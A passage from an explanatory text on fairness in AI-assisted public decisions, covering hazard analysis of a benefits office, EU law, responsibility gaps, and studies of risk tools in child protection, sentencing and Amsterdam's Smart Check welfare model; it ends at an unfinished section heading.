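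Safety engineers dealt with the same difficulty by starting from losses instead of parts. A *loss* is an outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. According to Kroll and colleagues, the analysis then covers as much of a system's development, operation and management as it needs to assess the paths to those losses. For practical reasons, Leveson limits the system to the parts over which its designers have some control. At a nuclear power plant, the wind and the nearest city may determine whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone. The release is part of the system, but the wind is part of the environment because engineers cannot control it.

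Suppose the city wants to keep households entitled to the benefit from losing their homes. High rents contribute to that loss, but the office can't set them, so they are part of the environment. The wording of the form and refusal letters is inside the boundary. People deterred from applying are also inside it, because they can lose their homes, although the office can change only what deters them.

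This reply has two weaknesses. First, control depends on who does the analysis, since the software company can change the caseworker's screen, the city can change staffing, and only parliament can change who qualifies. Different analysts will therefore draw different boundaries from the same losses. Second, somebody has to choose the losses, and a city that lists only fraud will find little reason to include the appeal body. People can still dispute the list, but it is short enough to publish, and critics can demand additions before the evidence comes in.

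### Hazard analysis in the benefits office

Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps.

*Losses and hazards.* The city might list two losses: a qualified applicant has no benefit when the rent is due, and the city pays people who do not qualify. It then looks for *hazards*, states of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case conditions. "The office keeps a refusal in force against a qualified applicant" is a hazard, and the worst case is an applicant with no savings. Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that the office must not keep such refusals in force. A further constraint limits the damage if it happens anyway, by requiring the office to discover and reverse a wrongful refusal before the next rent is due. Leveson warns against using "unsafe" in a hazard because it makes the definition circular. "Unfair" has the same problem, since an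 analyst who writes "the office treats applicants unfairly" still doesn't know what to look for.

Next the analyst draws the *control structure*, which shows who can direct whom and what information comes back. The caseworker can grant, refuse or ask for documents, and she receives the file and the flag. Her manager sets the number of files to close and receives a monthly count. The appeal body can overturn a refusal, but it sees only the cases people bring. Everyone in the drawing acts on beliefs about what is going on, which Leveson calls a *process model*, and these beliefs can be wrong. A caseworker might think a flag means a colleague has already found a problem. The drawing alone can expose gaps. For example, if no line runs from the appeal body back to the caseworker, she never learns which of her refusals were mistakes.

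*Unsafe control actions.* Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sorts the ways in which a command can cause a hazard into four types: it is missing, it is given when it shouldn't be, its timing or order is wrong, or it stops too soon or goes on too long. For the caseworker, this gives four things to prevent:

- She fails to clear a wrong flag.
- She refuses a qualified applicant.
- She asks for a missing payslip when the deadline for sending it has almost passed.
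- She suspends a payment and leaves it suspended after the applicant has explained the discrepancy.

*Loss scenarios.* Last, the analyst asks why any of this would happen. The caseworker might refuse a qualified applicant because the screen shows a flag without a reason and she has nine more files to close that day. The analyst also looks for correct actions that have no effect. For example, the caseworker might grant the benefit while the payment program keeps holding the money because nobody has closed the flag. Each scenario suggests a repair, such as showing the reason for a flag or closing it automatically when a caseworker grants the benefit.

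The model's flag can direct the payment program, while a caseworker decides what happens to the flag. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts STPA to AI, likewise treats an AI component as a controller in some contexts and as something under control in others. One of its cases is a hospital alarm that gives clinicians early warning about patients at risk. Even if an audit found the model's performance acceptable, a patient could die because a clinician misread an imperfect alert or trusted it too much.

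*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studied Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers in a Dutch city on who is eligible for welfare. Avola applies rules that people wrote from the law rather than using a trained model. The eight participants were staff of the municipality, the municipal ombudsman and civil society organisations. Six of them marked up a map of the system, and what they thought belonged to the system depended a good deal on their jobs. Municipal staff added the political bodies above the office, civil society staff added routes for complaint, such as the data protection authority, and ombudsman staff added counsellors and support organisations.

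In the researchers' loss scenarios, out-of-date personal data leads Avola to a wrong recommendation, and a caseworker accepts it because she thinks software that "implements the law" cannot be biased. The applicant's complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. The city keeps no error figures, so nobody sees a pattern or asks the developer for a correction. The ombudsman then asks how the city checked the software and receives a document that mentions "legal tests" without describing them.

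All of this is hypothetical, and the researchers found no evidence that the tool had violated fundamental rights. They interviewed neither the developers nor anyone who had applied for welfare. But the information really is missing. In the city's own impact assessment, the answer to a question about error measures was that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

### Where the law draws the line

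The EU AI Act draws several system boundaries and sets separate duties for each. Providers of *general-purpose models*, such as the large language models that other companies build into their products, must document their models and give those companies the information they need. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". Providers of *high-risk* AI systems have a longer list of duties, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, instructions for use (Article 13) and a design that lets people oversee the system (Article 14). Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep its logs.

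The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits, so the software company in the example has the provider's duties and the city has the deployer's. But under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

Article 27 comes closest to a duty about the whole deployment. It requires public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. Testing the model would provide almost none of the information the assessment must include: the process in which the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what happens if things go wrong, including how people can complain.

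The effect of Article 27 is uncertain. The city that uses Avola had already carried out a fundamental-rights assessment, which contained no error rate. De Troya and colleagues regard the Dutch form of the assessment as a way to help the organisation reflect rather than a strict test for outside auditors. The Act may not cover Avola, since recital 12 excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

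The EU has also postponed these high-risk duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. The Act's main duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, more than two years before most of its duties on high-risk deployments take effect. In the meantime, data-protection and administrative law already bind a city.

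Part of data-protection law concerns the line between a recommendation and a final decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. In one case, the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score for a woman who then failed to get a loan. When she asked about the score, SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and argued that its clients made the decisions.

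In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The EU court gave "decision" a broad meaning, partly because a narrow one would leave a gap in people's protection. SCHUFA, the agency that calculated the score, would owe no explanation if it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain the score because it does not know how SCHUFA arrived at it.

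The legal status of a score therefore depends on what people do with it. The same number can be a decision at one bank and advice at another. If caseworkers in the benefits office refuse nearly everyone the model flags, the flag probably counts as a decision, however the provider describes it. It probably doesn't if they look into each flag and often clear it. The court set no percentage, and the office differs from the SCHUFA case in that the city both runs the software and makes the decisions, which leaves less of a gap in legal protection. But a city can't tell whether its flags count as decisions without looking at what its caseworkers decide.

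### When everyone is responsible

If fairness is a property of a whole deployment, each person involved can blame someone else when the result is unfair. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described this as the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Here, the software company built what the city ordered, the city bought a product that had passed its tests, the manager kept to her budget, and the caseworker acted on the software's flag.

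Leveson describes a similar problem in engineering. When two controllers act on the same process side by side, each may assume the other is dealing with it. The provider may expect the city to watch for wrong flags while the city expects the provider to. A single chain of command makes it clearer who does what, but reacts more slowly and depends more on each link.

Blame can also fall on one person who had little power to prevent the harm. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame went to the operators, although a light on their panel showed only that a valve had received the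 command to close, not that it had closed.

A caseworker who "has the final say" is an obvious candidate for this role. In the Avola study, a participant from a civil society organisation suggested that caseworkers might be short of time and reluctant to disagree with the software, since they would have to justify their disagreement to quality-assurance staff. Kroll and colleagues complain more broadly that many AI safety methods end up shifting responsibility to users and front-line developers.

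The usual reply is that a property can belong to a whole while the duties that produce it belong to particular people. Stopping a plane safely takes brakes, software and a crew. Leveson nevertheless gives each its own responsibilities and traces every one of them to a constraint. The brake control unit must pulse the brakes in a skid, for instance, and the crew must switch the unit off and brake by hand if it malfunctions. For the constraint that the benefits office must not keep wrongful refusals in force, the duties might be:

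- The caseworker checks the reason for a flag before she refuses anyone.
- The manager sets a workload that leaves time for this.
- The appeal body tells the manager which refusals it has overturned, and why.
- The manager reports patterns of wrong flags to the provider.
- The provider corrects the model or explains why it won't.

If a wrongful refusal stays in force, an investigator can go down the list and find out who did not do their part. This reply works only if each person has the information, time and authority that the duty requires. The caseworker's duty is empty if the screen never shows a reason, and giving it to her anyway would make her a crumple zone with a job description. (Philosophers of human control have a related *tracing condition*, on which an outcome must lead back to a person who could understand it and answer for it.)

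Such a list still covers only problems that somebody foresaw, so someone also needs the duty of watching the whole deployment. The city is best placed to do this because it sees both the flags and the decisions, but it may depend on its supplier even to learn what its own software has done. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside developer for data about its algorithmic system. When the state auditor asked for data, the agency failed to provide it completely and on time.

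Kalkar and colleagues want independent verification organisations, licensed bodies of experts, to check deployed systems as well as models. Each finding would apply only within a stated "evaluation boundary". The verifier would record the system's version, its permitted and excluded uses, who operates it, whom it affects, who has the authority to decide, and what the evaluation left out. A finding about one city's benefits office would not automatically apply to another city using the same software, or to the same city after a substantial update. Developers would have to share information with the verifier, and "insufficient evidence" would be a valid result, so that nobody could gain by withholding information.

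American lawmakers have mostly chosen a narrower boundary. In September 2026 California enacted SB 813, which lets the state recognise verification organisations but does not require anyone to use them. An Illinois law of July 2026 requires yearly independent audits from 2028, but only of large frontier developers and only for catastrophic risks. Connecticut's pilot scheme, which became law in May, is closer to what Kalkar and colleagues propose, because up to five approved organisations will assess AI systems rather than models. Their paper reports no results yet, and all four authors work for organisations with an interest in AI evaluation.

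A verifier could also become another party for everyone else to blame. Before the 2008 financial crisis, according to Kalkar and colleagues, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could go to another agency if they did not get the top rating. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose that a separate fund choose and pay the verifier. That would make it harder to shop for a favorable result, but the city would still have to decide how to respond when a system fails verification.

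## Fairness of decisions that people make with a model

When people decide with a model's help, a claim that the deployment is fair should cover the final decision, D, as well as the model's recommendation, R. Suppose the caseworkers in the benefits office decide which applicants to investigate for possible fraud. D is 1 if a caseworker investigates an applicant and 0 otherwise, and R is 1 if the model flags the application and 0 otherwise.

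The simplest test of fairness in D is whether caseworkers investigate the same share of each group. An analyst might prefer to compare false positive rates, which here are the shares of each group's *qualified* applicants whom caseworkers investigate. The calculation below works for either measure.

### Flag rates and responses to flags

For any group of applicants, the share that caseworkers investigate is

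P(D = 1 | group) = Σ over r of P(D = 1 | R = r, group) × P(R = r | group)

The formula multiplies how often the model makes each recommendation for a group by how often caseworkers investigate that group when they see it, then adds up the results. The first rate, P(R = r | group), depends on the model and its cut-off, and the second, P(D = 1 | R = r, group), depends on the caseworkers. The formula is a basic rule of probability, so it holds in every office, including one where the model gives a score from 1 to 20 instead of a flag.

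Suppose the model flags 30% of applications from group A and the same share from group B. Caseworkers investigate 60% of the flagged applications from A and 90% of those from B. They also investigate 5% of the unflagged applications from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the application | 30% | 30% |
| Caseworkers investigate a flagged application | 60% | 90% |
| Caseworkers investigate an unflagged application | 5% | 5% |
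| Caseworkers investigate, all applications | 21.5% | 30.5% |

For A the sum is 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.215, and for B 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.305. The model flags A and B at the same rate, so the gap of 9 percentage points in investigations comes entirely from how caseworkers respond to flags. An accurate audit of the model would miss this gap, as with the two screening stages earlier.

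The provider could close the gap by making the model flag the two groups at different rates. If the model flagged only 19.4% of group B, caseworkers would investigate about 21.5% of each group.

Whether the original gap is unfair depends on why caseworkers treat the flags differently. They may distrust people in group B. Alternatively, a large employer of people in group A may send faulty payroll data, which sets off false flags that caseworkers can recognise from the file. In that case they are right to clear those flags, and the gap results from careful work. If the office knows which applicants are qualified, comparing only those applicants would help to separate the two explanations.

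The formula also can't predict what will happen if the provider changes the model, because caseworkers may respond differently to the new one. If they learn that it now flags fewer people in group B, they might take each remaining flag more seriously, and some of the gap would return.

### Hiding the group from the model

Removing sex, ethnicity or another protected characteristic from a model's inputs is a common way to make the model fairer, but it can fail when a person makes the decision. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) uses a formal model to show how.

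Their decision-maker has to estimate something about a person, such as how well an applicant would do a job. She sees the applicant's group and other features, and an algorithm gives her the average result of past people with the same other features. The *group-blind* version averages over both groups, while the *group-aware* version averages only over the applicant's own group. She starts with a belief about how far apart the groups are and revises it as a good statistician would, giving more weight to whichever evidence is more certain.

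Suppose that, among people with the same features, the two groups differ by 2 points on average, but the decision-maker believes they differ by 10. If software applied the algorithm's number directly, the group-aware version would produce a disparity of about 2 points, and the group-blind version would eliminate it.

It does not work once she makes the estimate herself. The group-blind average may teach her that such applicants do better overall than she thought, so she raises her estimates for both groups. But it contains no information about the difference between them, and she goes on placing them 10 points apart. The group-aware averages do contradict her belief. In the simplest version of the model, with equal numbers of past cases from each group, her expected disparity becomes

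(σ² × δ + (n/2) × τ² × Δ) / (σ² + (n/2) × τ²)

Here δ is the gap she believed existed, Δ is the true gap, σ² is how much individual results vary, τ² is how unsure she was of her belief, and n is the number of past cases. The formula is a weighted average of the believed gap and the true one. If the past cases have three times the weight of her belief, the disparity falls from 10 points to (10 + 3 × 2) / 4 = 4. With more cases, it approaches the true gap of 2 points.

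Gillis and colleagues then prove a general version. If a decision-maker overestimates the gap between two groups and there are enough past cases, she will, with high probability, treat the groups more equally with the group-aware prediction than with the group-blind one or no prediction. If the groups do differ somewhat, her estimates will also be more accurate, so she doesn't have to trade accuracy for equality.

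Withholding the group therefore fails to reduce disparity when the decision-maker can see the group anyway, believes the gap is larger than it is, and can be persuaded by evidence. If she underestimates the gap, group-aware averages will widen the disparity. If her belief is dogmatic, the averages will not change it. The proof also assumes that the past data are unbiased and that she wants to be accurate, so it does not cover someone who knows the facts and dislikes the group. Automating the group-blind prediction would still reduce the disparity to zero. The theorem covers only which prediction to give a human decision-maker, so it does not settle whether a human should make the decision.

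Gillis and colleagues also ran an online experiment, which they describe as preliminary in the September 2023 version of their paper. The 1,241 participants guessed how well strangers had done on a maths test and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, plus the average score of similar people. This average included both men and women for some participants and only people of the test-taker's gender for others.

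Women had done better than men overall. Participants with the combined average predicted the opposite, while those with separate averages predicted no clear difference. The cause seems to have differed from the mechanism in the theorem, although the result resembles what the theorem predicts. When the profiles of men and women were balanced for age and education, participants with the combined average rated the two about equally. Their mistake was about how education relates to performance among women, who less often had a four-year degree. In the balanced profiles, separate averages increased the difference between ratings of women and men, though they brought the ratings of women closer to the truth. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a group-blind prediction need not lead to group-blind decisions, but it gives less support to the theorem's exact mechanism.

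### Child protection in Allegheny County

Workloads, laws and the experience of staff also affect decisions in real offices. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) since 2016 to help decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate, or *screen in*. The tool gives a risk score, and workers can depart from it for most reports.

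Researchers published *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* in 2022. That April, the county told them that it used different data and exclusions for its own analysis, and sent them a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated every calculation in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The new data had a more reliable identifier for each child and a better marker for families with an open case, whom the study excludes because workers have no choice about them. The researchers also removed other reports, including those from truancy courts. The number of records on children reported after the tool's introduction fell from 51,750 to 35,697.

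| Share of children screened in | First analysis: Black | First analysis: white | Corrected: Black | Corrected: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 50.5% | 42.7% |
| Tool alone (inferred) | 71.0% | 51.0% | 67.9% | 50.0% |
| Workers using the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 50.2% | 43.1% |

In the corrected analysis, the tool alone would have produced a gap of 17.9 percentage points between the screen-in rates of Black and white children, against 7.1 points for workers using it. The first analysis had put these gaps at 20 and 9 points, so the correction did not change the main finding. Workers also screened in fewer children of both races than the tool would have, which tends to shrink a gap measured in percentage points. But the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate was also lower, at 1.16 for the workers against 1.36 for the tool alone.

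Two other results changed in the corrected analysis. The share of children whom workers investigated had seemed to rise by about 10 percentage points after the tool arrived, but after the correction it hardly changed. The tool alone had looked more accurate than the workers (51.0% against 46.5%), but then looked slightly less accurate (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is more accurate. They had doubts about the measure anyway, because the decision to investigate can itself affect the outcomes that the tool predicts, and because workers are not trying to predict the same things.

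The tool never decided anything by itself, so the "tool alone" figures are the shares of children it rated high-risk, assuming that an automated office would investigate all of them and nobody else. A county that automated the decision might choose a different cut-off and so have a different gap.

The first row of the table matters as much as the comparison with the tool. Workers left a gap of 7.8 points before the tool and 7.1 points with it. They prevented the disparity that full automation would have caused, but racial gaps were about the same as if the county had never bought the tool. Other things may have changed over the same years, and workers could have chosen different children at similar rates. Still, the before-and-after comparison gives less reason to think the tool made child protection fairer than the original study's title does.

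### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, which could isolate the effect of giving staff a tool in a way that a before-and-after comparison can't. The trial covered 4,681 children reported between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and had to agree on whether to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. For the rest, the software showed no score.

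The score predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. It was based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. The workers knew this and had been warned in training not to decide by the score alone. They wrote the score down in 73% of the cases where they could see it.

Grimon and Mills measured harm through hospital records, which neither the workers nor the tool's developers controlled. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into an index, and access to the tool lowered this index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% (p = 0.068). The 90% confidence interval runs from a fall of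 about 2% to one of about 39%, so the evidence that injury admissions fell is fairly strong, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

The workers seem to have achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores. They did not do it by obeying the score, since they investigated high-scoring children no more often when they could see it. They investigated about 30% of children with or without the tool, but the children they decided not to investigate when they had it later had fewer of the relevant hospital visits than those passed over by teams without it. An auditor who checked only how closely decisions followed the score would have concluded that the tool made no difference.

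The racial results are much less certain, because only 170 of the children were Black. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children about 20 percentage points more often than other children. With it, the estimated gap was 13 points smaller, but the margin of error easily includes no change. The effect appears to come from children with scores below the median. For that half of the sample, Grimon and Mills report a gap without the tool of 60 points in their text but 43 in their regression table. With the tool, the gap almost disappeared, a statistically significant change. But some groups in the comparison contain as few as 23 Black children, and their preregistered analysis, which uses the full range of scores instead of a split at the median, showed no significant change.

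The gaps in the harm index between Black, Hispanic, female or low-income children and everyone else shrank by an estimated 55% to 82%, but none of these changes is statistically significant, alone or together. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, but it came from an error in using a statistics package, which the current version corrects. The trial gives decent evidence that the tool reduced harm, some reassurance that it did not make disparities worse, and only weak evidence that it reduced them.

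The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because state law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the score. A child with no history in the system, for example, would get a low score even if the caller clearly described sexual abuse. To estimate how the algorithm would have done alone, Grimon and Mills ranked the children in the group without the tool by score and assumed that it would have selected the top 30% for investigation. This rule would have led to investigations of Hispanic and low-income children more often than the workers' decisions did. Workers with the tool also had smaller gaps by race, ethnicity, gender and income than the algorithm alone, though some of these differences are imprecise. On child harm, they did somewhat better than even a generous estimate for the algorithm, but the difference was not statistically significant.

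This comparison favours the workers, since they had heard the allegation and the algorithm didn't have it as an input. It is a good reason not to automate decisions with *this* tool, but the trial can't rule out that an algorithm that used the text of the call would do better.

### Judges and risk scores

The evidence about discretion from courts is less encouraging. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a risk score when they sentenced people for certain nonviolent felonies. A low score came with a recommendation to keep the person out of jail or prison, but the judge could ignore it.

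Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just on either side of the low-risk cut-off. Those who barely qualified as low-risk were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter, so judges did respond to the score. But fewer than half of the defendants recommended for an alternative to jail or prison received one, and the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

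Adopting the tool did not detectably change racial disparities in sentencing across the state, though the estimates can't rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for Black defendants. Stevenson and Doleac repeated the analysis over two, six and seven years of data in their online appendix (2023) and again found no significant change. However, the 2019 paper found that racial disparities grew in the courts where judges responded most to a low-risk rating.

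Both parts of the formula contributed to that increase. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges also gave them harsher sentences than they gave white defendants with the same score. According to the appendix, in the first years of the tool, Black defendants across the state received sentences about 27% longer than those of white defendants with the same risk score. The difference was still about 13% after the analysis controlled for the judge, the sentence that the guidelines recommended, and a second risk measure. Some of the remaining difference may reflect facts about the cases that are missing from the data.

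This doesn't mean that judges should have followed the score. The 2019 simulations suggest that full compliance might have increased racial disparities slightly, though this result is not robust. The case for discretion is stronger for defendants under 23. Youth raises the predicted risk of reoffending, but judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for leniency. After the tool was introduced, young defendants' chance of going to jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. With full compliance, it would have risen by 15. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), reports the same conflict, since strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

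Grimon and Mills cite a 2019 study by Albright as evidence that people can override an algorithm's recommendations in ways that reinforce existing biases. Albright studied pretrial detention, the decision whether to hold a defendant before trial.

### What decides the direction

Human discretion reduced the tool's racial gap in Allegheny County, may have helped in Colorado, and left a gap in place or widened it in Virginia. These deployments differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate a cause, but they suggest several things to look for in a new deployment.

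An override can improve on the model only if the person has relevant information that the model lacks. The Colorado workers had the caller's account and knew that the score left it out. When they could see a score, their discussion notes more often mentioned siblings and custody, and more often used words about timing such as "new" or "prior". The gains were concentrated in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the workers from piecing together a family's history and left them more time for the current allegation, although they can't rule out that any number on the screen would have been a useful reminder.

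In Virginia, it is less clear what either the judges or the score added. Even under ideal conditions, Stevenson and Doleac could explain less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, and they don't know how much the score added to what judges had already seen in the file. Extra information can also make decisions worse. In the model of Gillis and colleagues, the decision-maker knows the applicant's group, which is not available to the group-blind algorithm, and she uses it to apply a mistaken belief.

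People also respond to a score according to their own aims and how a mistake would affect them. Several Virginia judges said in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A risk score can change how judges weigh those consequences. Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders only authorised *longer* sentences, for those with high scores, but average sentences fell after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac speculate that a low score protected judges from political criticism for leniency. If a caseworker in the benefits office has to answer for every fraud she misses but never hears about the honest applicants she investigated, she has a reason to follow every flag. This creates a gap between groups if she feels safer clearing flags for some groups than for others.

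Group discussion might also help, because a worker who wants to treat one family differently has to give colleagues a reason. Every Colorado decision needed a team's unanimous agreement, whereas in Virginia a single judge had the final say. In the trial, some disparities shrank more when the team was larger. But team sizes were not random, and Grimon and Mills had no individual decision-makers to compare with the teams. Discussion could also reinforce a prejudice that the group shares. It is therefore a plausible explanation for the Colorado results, but there is little direct evidence for it.

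Of these features, an organisation can most easily change how much freedom people have to override the model, but it first has to know who is using that freedom. Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions in eight American jurisdictions and points out that the officers who administer risk assessments can override them, as judges can. A judge may then see a recommendation that an officer has already altered, in which case R no longer reflects the model alone.

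An organisation can also restrict overrides in only one direction, for example by requiring an investigation above a certain score. Grimon and Mills looked at what this might have added in Colorado. Among children with the top score of 20 whom workers chose not to investigate, the harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when workers had no tool, and only 0.1 above when they had it. A mandatory rule would have found many of the overlooked cases in an office without the tool, but the investigations it added would have brought much less benefit where workers could already see the score.

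If an organisation removes all discretion, it investigates each group at the rate the model flags it. In the benefits office, that would close the 9-point gap, because the model flags both groups at the same rate. In Allegheny County, it would have widened the gap from 7.1 points to 17.9. The city can make the same comparison from its log of flags and decisions before it changes the rules on overrides. The log doesn't show whether caseworkers were right to clear the flagged applications they did. To find out, the city would have to investigate a random sample of those applications from each group.

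## Fairness of what an organisation does to people over time

Error rates for flags and decisions do not measure what applicants go through before and after a decision. The benefits office may eventually pay someone, but only after she has handed over her bank statements, waited six weeks and borrowed money for the rent. It may wrongly refuse someone else, who never appeals. A third applicant may fall behind with her bills while she waits, and then find that no landlord will take her.

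### Outcome, procedure and substance

Research on organisations, which Dolata and colleagues summarise, separates three aspects of fairness. *Distributive fairness* is about who receives what. *Reciprocal fairness* is about whether a person's treatment or benefit matches what she has put in. *Procedural fairness* is about how the organisation decides, and requires it to give the people affected a reason and let them put their side. An office can be fair in one of these ways and unfair in another. If it refuses the same share of qualified applicants in every group, its outcomes may be fair, but its procedure is unfair if it never explains its refusals or hears a reply. Another office's procedure may look fair because caseworkers explain every refusal and hear every objection, yet its outcomes are unfair if they believe one group less often.

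*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) instead contrasts formal and substantive fairness. *Formal* fairness means treating like cases alike at the moment of decision. *Substantive* fairness also depends on why the cases differ, in particular whether one social group has kept another down, and on what happens to the people the decision goes against. Suppose the benefit law requires twelve payslips from a single employer, and seasonal workers, most of them born abroad, cannot produce them. An office that turns them down makes no error, since they do not meet the conditions. It is formally fair, so any objection has to concern substantive fairness.

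Green starts from a conflict between two formal measures of fairness. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 100 in group A and 200 in group B are unqualified. A model flags 80% of the unqualified applicants in each group, and half of its flags in each group are correct. A flagged applicant is therefore equally likely to be unqualified in either group, which Green calls *sufficiency*. But the model wrongly flags 80 of the 900 qualified applicants in A (8.9%) and 160 of the 800 in B (20%), so it violates *separation*, which requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. No model can satisfy both measures unless it makes no mistakes or the groups have the same share of unqualified applicants.

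Green proposes changing what comes before and after the decision instead of choosing between the measures. His *relational response* reduces the difference between the groups. If more applications from B fail because the form handles irregular earnings badly, a better form might bring B's 200 closer to A's 100. His *structural response* reduces what people lose. If the city keeps paying while it checks, an applicant who is wrongly flagged has to make a phone call but doesn't lose a month's rent.

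This approach makes the mathematical conflict matter less, but the conflict remains wherever the groups still differ. Green's argument about accuracy is more persuasive. A perfect predictor of reoffending would satisfy both measures, yet it would lead courts to jail more Black defendants before trial if past discrimination had raised their actual risk.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most to build a fair model, then measured the results of using it on real people. The model, Smart Check, which the city began to design in 2019, screened welfare applications for signs of mistakes or fraud. Caseworkers already picked out suspicious applications for investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The city wanted to run fewer investigations, find problems in a higher share of them, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It gave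 its code and aggregate results to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, which ran its own tests.

The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. People can inspect how this type of model works. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

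According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision, so the flag did not decide who got the benefit. But the investigation is also something the city does to people, and a city policy adviser told reporters that more than half of the investigations of applications find no wrongdoing.

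The city had to choose a fairness measure, and the choice affected how biased the model looked. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Share of applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group (*false positive share*) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
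| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged (*false discovery rate*) | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the last measure and on non-Dutch applicants by the others. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered this a measure of the model's efficiency rather than of its effect on vulnerable groups.

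The reason is a good one, but the false positive share can be equal for two groups even when people with nothing to investigate are more likely to be flagged in one of them. The share is the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group that did not need investigating. The table implies that this proportion was about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch ones. If the city had brought both false positive shares to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch one.

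The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

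To correct the model, the city *reweighted* its training data. Past applications that had deserved investigation counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the nationality was Western. The city did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link in the data between features common among non-Western applicants and deserving investigation. On the old applications, reweighting nearly closed the gap between nationalities. But it widened the gap in false discovery rates and further disadvantaged full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other applicants.

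In mid-2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. This time, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations than the caseworkers did, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot, though the project's manager had wanted another year of testing. The city went back to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The register entry lists Smart Check as out of use, but still contains the claim that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

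### Why the bias changed direction

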